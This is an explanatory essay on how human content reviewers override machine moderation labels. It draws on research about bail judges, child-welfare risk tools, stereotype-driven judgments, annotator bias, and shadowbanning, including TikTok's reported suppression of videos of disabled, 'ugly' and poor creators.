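Barnoy's users saw only the text of each comment, without the article, the thread or the writer's name. Reviewers often have little more to go on, which can lead them to override a correct label. "See you after school" looks harmless on its own. But if the classifier also processed the sender's last twenty messages to the same child, its high score may reflect context the reviewer can't see.

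The reviewer can also have the advantage. Barnoy notes that the same words can be a friendly joke, targeted harassment or coded hate, depending on the context. A reviewer from the same country may recognise which politician a post is mocking, and one from the same community may know that its members use a slur as a greeting. In a language that the classifier handles badly, an ordinary fluent speaker may know more about a post than its score reflects.

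This kind of knowledge raises the break-even score. A reviewer who recognises 95% of violations and 90% of harmless posts improves on a calibrated machine at scores up to about 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the reviewer in the first example. But the same reviewer may know Kenyan satire well and little about American drag slang, so a single override policy for all reviewers and posts will be too strict in some cases and too loose in others.

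### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

The most detailed evidence on how good overrides are comes from outside content moderation. Angelova and colleagues chose bail decisions partly because the law gave judges a narrow task, which was to release most defendants while minimising how many missed a court date or were arrested again before their case ended. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of 37,855 cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

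Some overrides reflect only a different threshold. A lenient judge may agree with the algorithm about which defendants are riskiest but still release more of them. To measure skill separately from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct among those released with misconduct among the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest.

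Detained defendants have no chance to miss court or reoffend, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. They could do this by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone, because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift.

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. At the release rates the judges had chosen, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. The 2025 journal version has the same main results.

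The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were also generally fairer, with smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. They and the other judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked much the same on the factors it used. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race.

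A reviewer's override rate is a poor guide to how good the overrides are. If two reviewers each reject 18% of labels, one may be raising accuracy while the other lowers it.

Pressure to be careful may not help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon after the vote.

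A platform could run the bail comparison on its own reviewers. This would be easier in one respect, because a platform can ask a panel to judge the posts that reviewers removed, while a court can't find out what a detained person would have done. The platform would still have to decide whose judgment the panel should represent, which is the problem that Barnoy's ten comments raise.

### Child-welfare workers who caught wrong scores

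Human judgment looks better in research on child-welfare hotlines. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk from 1 to 20. For the most alarming cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

For a while, a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool, so some scores on the workers' screens were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had treated the faulty ones differently. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The workers had evidently noticed signs of danger that the displayed score didn't reflect.

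Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of the cases it marked this way by mistake. Below the highest scores, there was no comparable sign that they caught overestimates. If content reviewers behave the same way, they will find more of the violations the machine missed than of the harmless posts it wrongly flagged. Review will then help creators with inflated scores less than it helps the targets of abuse.

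The corrected score is the standard here, though it isn't the same as the truth about a child. The investigations gave some independent support for it. Among families in the 11-to-15 range that workers investigated, more than half of those with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still open the original records, which had the correct information even when the tool had misread it. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. A newer worker who had never decided without a score might not have done so well. Content reviewers who see only a post, a label and a highlighted word have no equivalent records to check.

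#### The racial gap in Allegheny County

A second group of researchers asked whether the same workers made the tool's decisions fairer. They published their answer in 2022, then repeated the analysis after the county sent them better data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the repeated analysis. The table gives the corrected shares of children whose cases were, or would have been, investigated.

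| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool deciding alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

In the original analysis, the gap was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it, so the main result held after the correction. Using the tool alone would also have led to more children being investigated overall, which could inflate the gap in percentage points. But the relative gap was also larger for the tool alone. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% more likely when workers decided.

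The first two rows are almost the same, though. The workers prevented the tool from widening the racial gap but did little to narrow the gap that existed before it. This fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding, from much of the same period, that the tool neither clearly increased nor clearly reduced racial disparities.

A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues couldn't determine which was more accurate. They add that investigating a family can change what later happens to the child, and that the workers weren't trying to predict the same outcome as the tool.

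#### A randomised trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in another county, where teams of about five workers decide together which reported families to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the team could consult a score for the child's risk of entering foster care, but didn't have to follow it. Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records, which gave them a measure of harm that didn't depend on the child-welfare agency.

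Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although those teams investigated no more families overall. Teams with the score also investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores, without a detectable increase in harm. Only 4% of the children in the sample were Black, so that result is tentative. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but those changes weren't statistically significant.

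The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history, let them think about what had changed since. The improvement didn't come from investigating more of the children with high scores. It was concentrated in complicated cases, including those in which workers wrote that they were unsure. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but they had to simulate that comparison because the law and practical obstacles ruled out letting an algorithm decide.

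These findings are consistent with the ones about judges, because the trial mainly compared people who had a tool with people who didn't, while the bail study compared people who had a tool with the tool itself. A tool can improve people's decisions even if they would do better still by never overriding it.

Still, the workers' discretion may have looked more useful because they discussed each case in a group and checked records that the score didn't cover. The bail judges usually decided alone, from a short report, before they had spoken to the defendant. A content reviewer with 19 seconds for each post is in a position more like the judges' than the workers'.

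### Selective adherence

Overrides can be unfair even when they are accurate on average. Suppose two groups each have 100 posts with a score of 0.6, all labelled "remove", and 40 in each group are harmless. The reviewer from the first example would keep 28 of the 40 in each group. Another reviewer keeps 34 from one group and 22 from the other. Both reviewers recognise 70% of the harmless posts, but the second wrongly removes 6 from one group and 18 from the other.

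Reviewers can override a correct prediction because of what public administration researchers call selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. In one experiment, people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so the problem was not a special trust in machines.

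Reviewers may override correct predictions out of a broader habit of favouring advice that matches their own judgment. In an experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. People who behave like this can catch a machine's mistakes when their own judgment is sound, but if they are prejudiced, they will reject the fair recommendations that might have corrected them.

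There are signs of the same pattern in real bail decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study by Albright, in which Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The racial gap grew after the state introduced the ratings, partly because of these overrides and partly because judges in whiter counties followed the ratings more closely.

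The Wikipedia study by TeBlunthuis and colleagues gives mixed evidence for selective adherence. If it occurred, flags should have the largest effect on editors whom moderators already distrust. That wasn't true of unregistered editors, but may have been true of registered editors without a profile page. Flags also draw attention to an edit, so neither result isolates selective adherence.

To detect selective adherence, a platform would have to take posts whose correct labels are known and compare each group's override rates separately for "remove" and "fine" labels. A single override rate can hide the problem, because a reviewer who too often releases one group's violations and removes another group's harmless posts may override just as many labels as a colleague who treats both groups alike.

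## How stereotypes and identity cues enter the decision

Selective adherence requires machine advice for the reviewer to follow or reject, but stereotypes can affect a decision without it. This can happen whenever a post has more than one plausible reading and some hint of who wrote it, such as a name, a profile picture, a dialect or a topic.

The message "You're dead when I see you" may be a threat or a joke to a friend who gave away the ending of a film. The rest of the conversation would probably show which. A reviewer who has only the message and the sender's photograph must guess, and the photograph can sway the guess.

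### Why unclear posts leave the most room

Suppose a reviewer believes that 50% of the queued posts by members of group A break the rules, but only 30% of those by members of group B. (Both numbers are invented.) If the reviewer combines this belief with what the post contains, then:

odds that the post breaks the rule = odds the reviewer started with × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common such wording is in posts that break the rule than in harmless ones. The table shows how likely the reviewer thinks a violation is after reading each of three posts.

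| Strength of the evidence in the post | If the writer seems to be from group A | If the writer seems to be from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 (looks harmless) | 5% | 2% |
| 1.5 (slightly suspicious) | 60% | 39% |
| 20 (looks like a violation) | 95% | 90% |

A reviewer who removes every post above 50% treats the groups alike in the first and last rows. In the middle row, the reviewer removes the post if a member of group A wrote it but leaves the same words up if a member of group B did. Sending reviewers the posts the model is uncertain about fills their queue with posts like the one in the middle row.

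The stereotype could be accurate for everything the two groups post and still mislead the reviewer about the posts in the queue. If a classifier inflates group A's scores, the reviewer should be more lenient with group A at any given score, but the stereotype encourages the reviewer to be stricter.

*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu et al., 2026) cites field studies that lend some support to this argument. Moderators in those studies struggled to stay neutral when policies were vague or work pressure was high, and they were stricter with people who wrote bluntly or in everyday speech.

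Stereotypes about how a group behaves are only one way identity affects a decision. A reviewer who holds no stereotypes may still misread a dialect or an in-joke because it is unfamiliar. A reviewer who understands the post perfectly may still have to apply a rule that treats its topic, or the kind of body it shows, as suspect. Hiding the writer's name and picture might weaken a stereotype, but it doesn't fix a bad rule, and it can make unfamiliar speech harder to interpret.

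### The same post under different names

Few researchers have measured the effect of a stereotype by itself, which requires keeping the post the same and changing only the person who appears to have written it. For *Who Gets Flagged?*, Feezell, Conroy and colleagues ran such an experiment in July 2021 with 2,500 members of an American survey panel.

The participants saw four short feeds that imitated Twitter, each with one inflammatory post and two decoys, and ticked any post they would report for violating the platform's standards. The researchers had written the inflammatory posts to provoke people without breaking the usual rules. One told a politician to "burn in hell", and another called all police officers racist. In four versions of the posts, a name and photograph presented the writer as a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman, and a fifth version did not identify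 the writer.

Feezell and colleagues expected people to report women and Black writers more often, and to go easier on writers of their own race or gender. They found neither effect. None of the four identities detectably changed how often people reported a post, compared with a version that didn't identify the writer. The cues were easy to read. In a separate check, 37 people correctly identified the race of the person in the photographs 94% of the time and the gender 93% of the time. Participants' politics mattered more than the writer's identity. Democrats reported all four posts more often than Republicans did.

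This is good evidence against a large, general bias in what users report. It also counts somewhat against the argument from ambiguity, because participants reported roughly four in ten of the inflammatory posts, so they clearly disagreed about them. But people can disagree while each feels certain. A Democrat who was sure that a post went too far would have had little reason to rely on the photograph, and neither would a Republican who was sure that it didn't.

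The experiment differed from a review queue in other ways. All the posts were in standard English. Participants had no quota to meet, and people answering a survey may take more care to be fair than people working through 1,500 items. The participants were also deciding what to report, and a report only sends a post to a reviewer.

Two larger survey experiments varied the message along with details about the writer or the setting. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States a total of 20,976 made-up posts that imitated real hate speech. People's judgments depended most on the type and severity of the message and less on the context. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* asked 2,564 people whether they would remove posts that denied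 an election result, the Holocaust or climate change, or that opposed vaccination. The account holder's identity, party and number of followers had little or no effect on the answers.

Hate speech and Holocaust denial belong mostly in the bottom row of the table, where the content is strong enough to outweigh a belief about the writer. These results fit the argument for such posts but provide little evidence about the posts in the middle.

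People respond to race online when they have less other information. *Racial bias in social media connections crosses political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes a large field experiment on Twitter in which users followed Black accounts back less often than white ones, whatever the users' politics. Users have no rule for whom to follow, and little else to judge a stranger's account by. Ignoring an account is a much smaller act than removing a post, so this is only a hint that identity matters more when the content gives less clear grounds for a decision.

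A direct test would have working reviewers judge messages that vary in both the writer's apparent identity and how clearly they break the rules. If the argument is right, the writer's photograph would affect decisions about an ambiguous threat like "You're dead when I see you" but would hardly affect decisions about one that gives an address and a date.

### Speech that the reviewer doesn't know

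A creator's identity can also work in their favour. The evidence comes from annotators, who label the posts used to train classifiers.

MIT Technology Review's *Google's algorithm for detecting hate speech looks racially biased* describes 2019 research in which one classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets by African American authors. The classifier had learned from human labels, and the researchers also tested whether they could change how people label.

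Annotators who learned that a tweet was probably in African American English were less likely to call it offensive. A stereotype of Black people as aggressive would have made them more likely to do so. Information about the dialect probably helped them interpret the tweet, because a word that sounds hostile in one dialect can be an ordinary form of address in another.

The researchers suggested giving annotators more context of this kind, including the writer's race. According to Fortune (2019), Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective API, agreed that context matters but did not say whether it would adopt the idea or where its own annotators came from.

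Extra context helps only if the reader is willing to use it charitably. In a later experiment, 641 annotators of different races, attitudes and political leanings rated the same 15 posts, some anti-Black, some in African American English and some merely vulgar. Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less toxic and the posts in African American English as more toxic.

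If reviewers with such beliefs review a queue, Black creators lose more harmless posts, and more of the abuse aimed at them stays up. Those reviewers would also tend to agree with a classifier trained on like-minded annotators' judgments, so they would accept the wrong labels that most need an override.

The annotators in both experiments were not trained reviewers. Reviewers work with written guidelines, colleagues and quality checks, which could reduce the influence of personal attitudes. But they have less time for each post and often work in another country.

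Personal attitudes predict what people want platforms to remove. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed people in ten countries a hateful post based on an example from X's moderation guidelines. Political ideology and views on free speech predicted whether they wanted action against it, even though the example was meant to make the rule clear.

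University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* reports that volunteer moderators in more than a hundred Reddit communities were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. Unlike the annotation experiments, this research concerns real removals. But Reddit's moderators choose their communities and often write the rules, and political opponents are a different kind of group from a racial minority. Moderators may also be influenced more by whether they agree with a comment's politics than by any stereotype about its writer.

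### Reviewers from the group under attack

If unfamiliarity with a group causes errors, a platform could send posts about that group to reviewers who belong to it. *Reducing the Emotional Distress of Content Moderators through LLM-based Target Substitution* (Jafari and Allan) reports that people judged hate speech most accurately when it was aimed at their own group.

The study's 25 participants were students: nine women, seven Muslims and nine LGBTQ people, eight of whom also identified as women. Each judged 40 short texts, 20 about their own group and 20 about others. To test whether it would make the work less upsetting, the researchers used a language model to replace the target in half of the texts with a fictional one, so that an insult to a real community became an insult to hobbits or sorceresses.

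Hiding the target's identity reduced average distress, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.54 to 0.46 for texts about the student's own group and from 0.57 to 0.42 for texts about other groups. But the target's identity is part of what makes a text hate speech, and overall accuracy fell from 83% to 72% when students couldn't see it.

Students were only slightly more accurate on texts about their own group than on texts about other groups. With the original wording, they were right about 82% of the texts on other groups and about 83% of all texts. Because they judged equal numbers of each kind, their accuracy on their own group must have been about 84%. They made roughly 250 judgments of each kind, so the two-point gap amounts to about five judgments. Jafari and Allan did not test whether this gap could be due to chance. With the fictional targets, the gap was about six points.

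The mix of texts makes the figures even harder to interpret. Eight in ten were hate speech, so a student who called everything hateful would have scored 80%. Scores of 82% and 84% therefore do not show how well the students recognised harmless texts, which is what matters to a creator facing wrongful removal. Someone from the group might be better at spotting veiled abuse, recognising a friendly joke, or both, and an experiment with two harmless texts in ten can barely separate these skills.

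The makeup of the review team can matter even if no group is more accurate than another, because groups may have different thresholds for what is unacceptable. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) had people of different genders, races and sexual orientations judge the same comments, then used their answers to simulate which comments different sets of moderators would remove. It concluded that unequal representation among moderators leaves some groups less protected than others from comments they find toxic. The simulation deliberately leaves out the other parts of a platform's moderation system. Checking the result on a real platform would be difficult, because companies rarely disclose who their moderators are or how much weight their judgments carry.

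A team that tries to protect a group from abuse by removing everything the group finds hurtful may also wrongly remove more posts by the group's own members, particularly those who reclaim slurs that other members dislike. The disagreement among annotators of reclaimed slurs suggests that hiring a few people from a community doesn't tell a platform what the community as a whole thinks.

### Reports of racism on a neighbourhood platform

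A post's topic can count against it even if the reviewer has no view about the writer. Lee (2023), in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, had access to millions of posts on a social media platform for American neighbourhoods. Lee compared posts by people describing racial discrimination they had experienced with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race.

In this research, five widely used moderation algorithms from major platforms, including recent large language models, flagged a disproportionate share of the posts about racism as toxic. Ordinary users also flagged these posts disproportionately for removal. Because they were not employed reviewers, the result concerns which posts enter the review queue more than how reviewers handle them.

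The comparison with other unhappy posts makes a general dislike of complaints an unlikely explanation, but it can't isolate the effect of the writer's identity. Someone who reports racism may quote a slur, accuse a neighbour or name a race, and any of these could attract a flag. Algorithms that process only the text can respond only to the wording, whereas users may have responded to the wording, the subject, or the writer's name and picture. The design is close to real life, but unlike the experiment by Feezell and colleagues, it can't change the writer while keeping the words the same.

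The two results may both be right. Users might report a Black person and a white person equally often for the same insult, yet report posts describing racism more often than other complaints. People who suffer racism write most of those posts, so they would have more posts removed even if nobody looked at their photographs.

The harm extended beyond the people whose posts were flagged. In a follow-up experiment, seeing such a post suppressed gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and of their own place in it. Lee found that onlookers also felt more alienated from the platform. A count of wrongful removals leaves out all of these people, including anyone who decides not to describe a similar experience.

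The researchers then reworded the guidelines, which made people less likely to silence these posts. This worked across the political spectrum, which suggests that at least some of the flagging came from uncertainty about what the rule allowed. A few sentences would have been less likely to change a fixed hostility toward the writers. But Lee's thesis calls the rewording an empathy intervention, so it may have changed how people felt about the writers as well as how they understood the rule. It would also help to know whether people who read the new guidelines still flagged posts that described racism and did break a rule, for example by publishing a neighbour's address.

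On Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, the volunteers who decide what to remove were among those accused of silencing Black users. During the protests of 2020, BuzzFeed News reported that volunteer moderators were deleting posts and comments containing the phrase "Black Lives Matter" days after the company had tweeted it. Nextdoor said it took the concerns seriously. In a petition, users blamed "murky" guidelines for the silencing of Black voices, according to an NPR report on WLRN's website. In response, Nextdoor worked with the Stanford psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt, who later supervised Lee's thesis, on unconscious bias training for hundreds of thousands of moderators.

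That kind of training addresses beliefs about people, but the petitioners complained about the guidelines. The experiment with reworded guidelines suggests their complaint had merit. A volunteer who thinks "no politics" covers any mention of race will keep deleting such posts after the training.

Vague rules also make complaints about bias hard to interpret. Li and colleagues cite research finding that conservative, transgender and Black users all face frequent removals, but for different reasons. Conservatives often lost posts that were harmful and broke the rules, such as misinformation. Transgender and Black users more often lost posts about their own identities, which followed the rules or fell into a grey area. These findings rest mostly on users' own accounts, but they suggest that comparing groups by the number of posts they lose can be misleading, because two groups with equal removal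 rates can have very different rates of wrongful removal.

Moderation rules can single out bodies as well as topics, and TikTok once gave its moderators written rules that did this. A reviewer who follows such rules carefully will do more harm to the targeted creators than a careless one.

### When one side of a dispute is stronger

Reviewers' assumptions about who is credible can also depend on a person's power, as well as their race or gender. Power Echoes tested this with disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp. A customer posts a bad review, the business replies, and volunteers vote on which side is more reasonable. Businesses can challenge a review under the platform's rules against malicious reviews, so the review may be removed.

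Li and colleagues took 100 real disputes, half of which the site's volunteers had decided for the customer and half for the business. They then made new versions by adding one thing to one side's statement, which could be a claim that the platform's rules supported that side, a threat, an offer of compensation, technical language, an empty web link or a few irrelevant sentences. The main facts stayed the same.

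Fifty people each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the business to strong support for the customer. They were regular users of such sites with an average age of 26, which makes them fairly similar to the volunteers who do this work, but not to professional reviewers. Half also saw a suggestion "from AI" that the researchers had actually written, using the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's volunteers.

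With the original wording, participants didn't clearly favour either the customer or the business. Several of the wording changes moved them toward the business, often regardless of whose statement had changed. One participant thought a customer's threat was just emotion, while a business's threat was "normal or official". Participants took a business's offer of compensation as sincere, but a customer's request for a discount as opportunism. Technical terms sounded informed when a business used them and pretentious when a customer did.

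The table shows the results for the six changes that had a statistically significant effect in at least one group. The effect size is the average shift toward the business divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. Multiplying the effect size by that standard deviation gives the average shift in rating units.

| Change to one side's statement | Effect size without suggestions | Effect size with suggestions | Average shift without suggestions | Average shift with suggestions |
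|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that a rule supports it | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Threatens consequences | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Mentions compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Uses technical language | 0.24 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Adds irrelevant length | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Adds a web link | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

According to the paper's summary, the suggestions alleviated four biases, eliminated one, amplified one and introduced one. This doesn't match the paper's results, in which only five biases were significant without suggestions. With suggestions, three of those became weaker, one lost its significance, one became stronger, and a sixth bias appeared. The summary seems to include the bias toward technical language twice, as both alleviated and eliminated.

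A web link moved people toward the business by 0.26 without suggestions and 0.30 with them, so the "new" bias is barely a change. It became statistically significant mainly because the people who saw suggestions varied less in their responses, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect.

The increase for rule claims looks more substantial, and the interviews suggest why. Some of the suggestions cited rules, and participants took this as confirmation that the business's claim was sound. "Since AI has cited rules, it indicates that they are reliable," one said. Another trusted a link more because of "verification by AI", although nobody had verified it.

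Even so, when Li and colleagues compared the two groups' ratings directly, only the result for threats differed significantly, with people who saw suggestions supporting the business less. The difference for rule claims was well within what chance could produce. The direct comparison covered the original disputes and ten kinds of change, so one significant result out of eleven is weaker evidence than it would be alone. The experiment provides fairly good evidence that people read the same words differently depending on who is speaking, but much weaker evidence about how AI suggestions affect that tendency.

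Some of what the paper calls bias may also be reasonable. An empty link shouldn't affect anyone's judgment, but one of the added offers of compensation was a statement that the shop had given free snacks to customers who couldn't get in. Someone judging whether the shop behaved well could fairly consider that.

Participants also shifted toward the customer's side when a suggestion included reasons against one side. Reasons in favour of a side, or a mixture of both kinds, had no significant effect. Participants said that criticism of one side showed them faults in its argument that they had overlooked, whereas supporting reasons tended to repeat what they already thought.

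No group saw the same suggestions labelled as coming from human volunteers, so the changes may come from having a second opinion of any kind, as they partly did when Greek teachers saw an earlier grade. For a customer whose review is at stake, the content of the second opinion would matter more than who gave it. A note that merely mentioned rules seems to have helped the business, but the customer would have benefited from a note that the business had cited no actual rule.

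## Limiting a creator's reach without saying so

A platform can leave a customer's negative review online but show it to hardly anyone. The customer still finds it in the usual place and has no reason to think anyone made a decision about it. If the platform had removed the review, the customer could see that it was gone and complain.

If the platform doesn't tell the creator about a reach restriction like this, it is a shadowban.

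### Ways to hide a post

How much a restriction shrinks a creator's audience depends on how people find posts. TikTok delivers most views through its For You feed, as Ibrahim and Girmay explain in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026). Software chooses the videos in each user's feed, often from accounts the user doesn't follow. A video that TikTok keeps out of the feed stays on the creator's profile, but few strangers come across it.

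Platforms can also hide posts from searches and conversations. The first four restrictions in the table are the ones that Jaidka, Churina and colleagues looked for on Twitter (now X) in *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*

| Restriction | What other people experience | How a creator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Search suggestion ban | The account is missing from the names that appear as they type | Type the name from another account |
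| Search ban | The creator's posts are missing from search results | Search from another account |
| Ghost ban | The creator's replies are missing from conversations | Open the conversation from another account |
| Reply downtiering | The replies appear only after a click on "Show more replies" | Open the conversation from another account |
| Hashtag exclusion | The post is missing from the hashtag's page | Open that page from another account |
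| Exclusion from recommendations | The post doesn't appear in strangers' feeds | No direct test |
| Lower ranking | The post appears further down the feed | No direct test |

A creator can demonstrate a search ban with a few searches, but lower ranking in a feed is subtle by design, as Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*. Everybody's feed is different, so a post's absence from one is weak evidence that the platform demoted it.

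### What the reviewer decides

Platforms sometimes give reviewers written instructions to restrict posts showing a certain kind of person. The reviewer then only has to decide whether the person in the post is of that kind. TikTok once issued such instructions about disability, appearance and poverty.

Reviewers may also mark a post as unfit for recommendation even though it breaks no rule. Platforms call these posts "borderline". According to Inforrm (2022), Facebook and Instagram in 2018 became the first major platforms to admit demoting them, and YouTube, Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok later announced similar policies. Software does much of this demotion. When a person decides, there is probably more room for assumptions about the creator, because "borderline" is a vaguer standard than a ban on nudity or threats. The effort involved can also affect the decision, as with the moderators in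 India who avoided reducing a post's visibility because it took extra steps.

In other cases, software restricts a post first and a reviewer later confirms or lifts the restriction. Suppose a platform lowers the ranking of every post scored above 0.5 until someone reviews it. The woman's complaint about a stranger's insult scored 0.58, so few people see it before a reviewer clears it a day later. If a post normally reaches half of its remaining audience every 12 hours, she may have lost three-quarters of her audience by then. The platform's records would show only that a reviewer corrected a machine error.

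### Why these mistakes last

When a platform removes a post, the creator can usually see that it's gone and appeal, which gives someone a reason to review the decision. A creator who doesn't know about a restriction can't appeal, so a mistaken restriction lasts until it expires or the platform happens to check it.

In an example with invented numbers, a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts and wrongly imposes 1,000 shadowbans. If creators appeal a fifth of the removals and the platform reverses 60% of those, 120 posts are restored. No shadowbans are reversed on appeal, because the creators aren't told about them. A platform that measures its reviewers' mistakes by counting successful appeals would therefore find 120 mistakes among the removals and none among the shadowbans.

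Creators can sometimes contest a penalty outside the formal appeals system, but only if they know about it, and a shadowban is imposed without telling them. For *(In)visible moderation*, Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) spent five weeks observing removals and bans on Reddit and Twitch. On a Reddit forum for transgender users, people whose posts had disappeared complained publicly, and moderators sometimes replied with an explanation. On Twitch, the streamer Sukesha Ray returned after a month-long ban and told viewers about the legal action she had taken to get back.

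Creators also can't learn from a correct decision if they never hear of it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes an earlier study of Facebook, which removed some comments and told the commenters, but only filtered others from view. Removal made commenters less likely to post similar comments again, while filtering had no significant effect. The notice may explain the difference, but removal is also a harsher penalty, and Facebook chose between the two based on how badly a comment seemed to break the rules. In the 2026 paper's own trials, with 200,000 Nextdoor users, filtering changed the visibility of offensive content but not users' behavior.

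### TikTok's instructions to its moderators

In December 2019, Köver and Reuter revealed in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, published by the German site Netzpolitik, that TikTok had told moderators to restrict videos because of who appeared in them. A section of the rules covered people "susceptible to harassment or cyberbullying based on their physical or mental condition", with facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples.

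Moderators had to mark these videos "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country where the creator had uploaded them. For a creator in Germany, this reduced the potential audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. Videos of people whom TikTok considered particularly vulnerable got another tag, "Auto R", which took them out of the For You feed once they passed a certain number of views.

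The moderators saw these videos after 6,000 to 10,000 views, so the second restriction affected videos that were beginning to find an audience. The creator would have seen a video do fairly well and then stall, as many unrestricted videos do.

A source at TikTok told Köver and Reuter that moderators had about half a minute, on average, to judge whether somebody had one of these conditions. If a clip lasted only 15 seconds, a moderator who watched it once had another 15 seconds to decide whether a stranger was autistic, which nobody can reliably do. Unless the creator had mentioned autism in a hashtag or biography, the moderator could do little more than apply a stereotype of how autistic people look and behave.

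TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos automatically received the Auto R tag, whatever they contained. Some of these users posted about a disability, and others were fat and self-confident. Many displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary.

#### Appearance and poverty

In 2020, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* described a document with instructions for moderators to keep videos out of the For You feed if the person in them had an "abnormal body shape", "ugly facial looks", dwarfism, an "obvious beer belly", "too many wrinkles" or an eye disorder. The instructions applied especially when the person was the video's main subject.

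Slums, rural fields and dilapidated housing were also grounds for excluding a video, although beautiful rural scenery could be exempt. If a home had no obvious signs of poverty, moderators had to look for subtler ones, such as a crack in the wall or "old and disreputable decorations".

The two sets of rules had different stated aims. The disability rules presented the restriction as protection from bullying, while the appearance rules didn't mention bullying and were meant to attract new users. According to the second document, unattractive people and shabby homes could "decrease the short-term new user retention rate".

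TikTok's replies differed too. A spokeswoman told Netzpolitik that the company had adopted the disability rules early on to counter bullying, had never meant them to be permanent, and had since replaced them. Another spokesperson, Josh Gartner, told The Intercept that the appearance rules were likewise "an early blunt attempt at preventing bullying" and were already out of use when The Intercept obtained them. He also said that most of the livestream rules, which were separate from the rules on appearance and poverty, were no longer in use or, in some cases, had apparently never been in place.

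The bullying explanation fits the document that Netzpolitik obtained but not the one The Intercept published, which gave commercial reasons. Netzpolitik's documents show that TikTok's disability rules applied until at least September 2019. The Intercept's sources said moderators were using the appearance rules until at least late 2019, but The Intercept could not establish how widely.

Restricting these creators was company policy, not a reviewer's private bias. According to Köver and Reuter's source, moderators had repeatedly pointed out problems with the disability rules, and decision-makers in China had dismissed their comments. A moderator who hid every disabled person's video would have scored well on a check of how accurately people followed the instructions, while letting the videos through would have counted as errors.

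### Denials and glitches

Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook have all denied shadowbanning or distanced themselves from it, according to the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*. Yet several of them openly demote borderline posts. The denials and the demotions could both be consistent if companies define "shadowban" more narrowly than users do, for instance as making a person completely invisible, while users also include any undisclosed drop in ranking.

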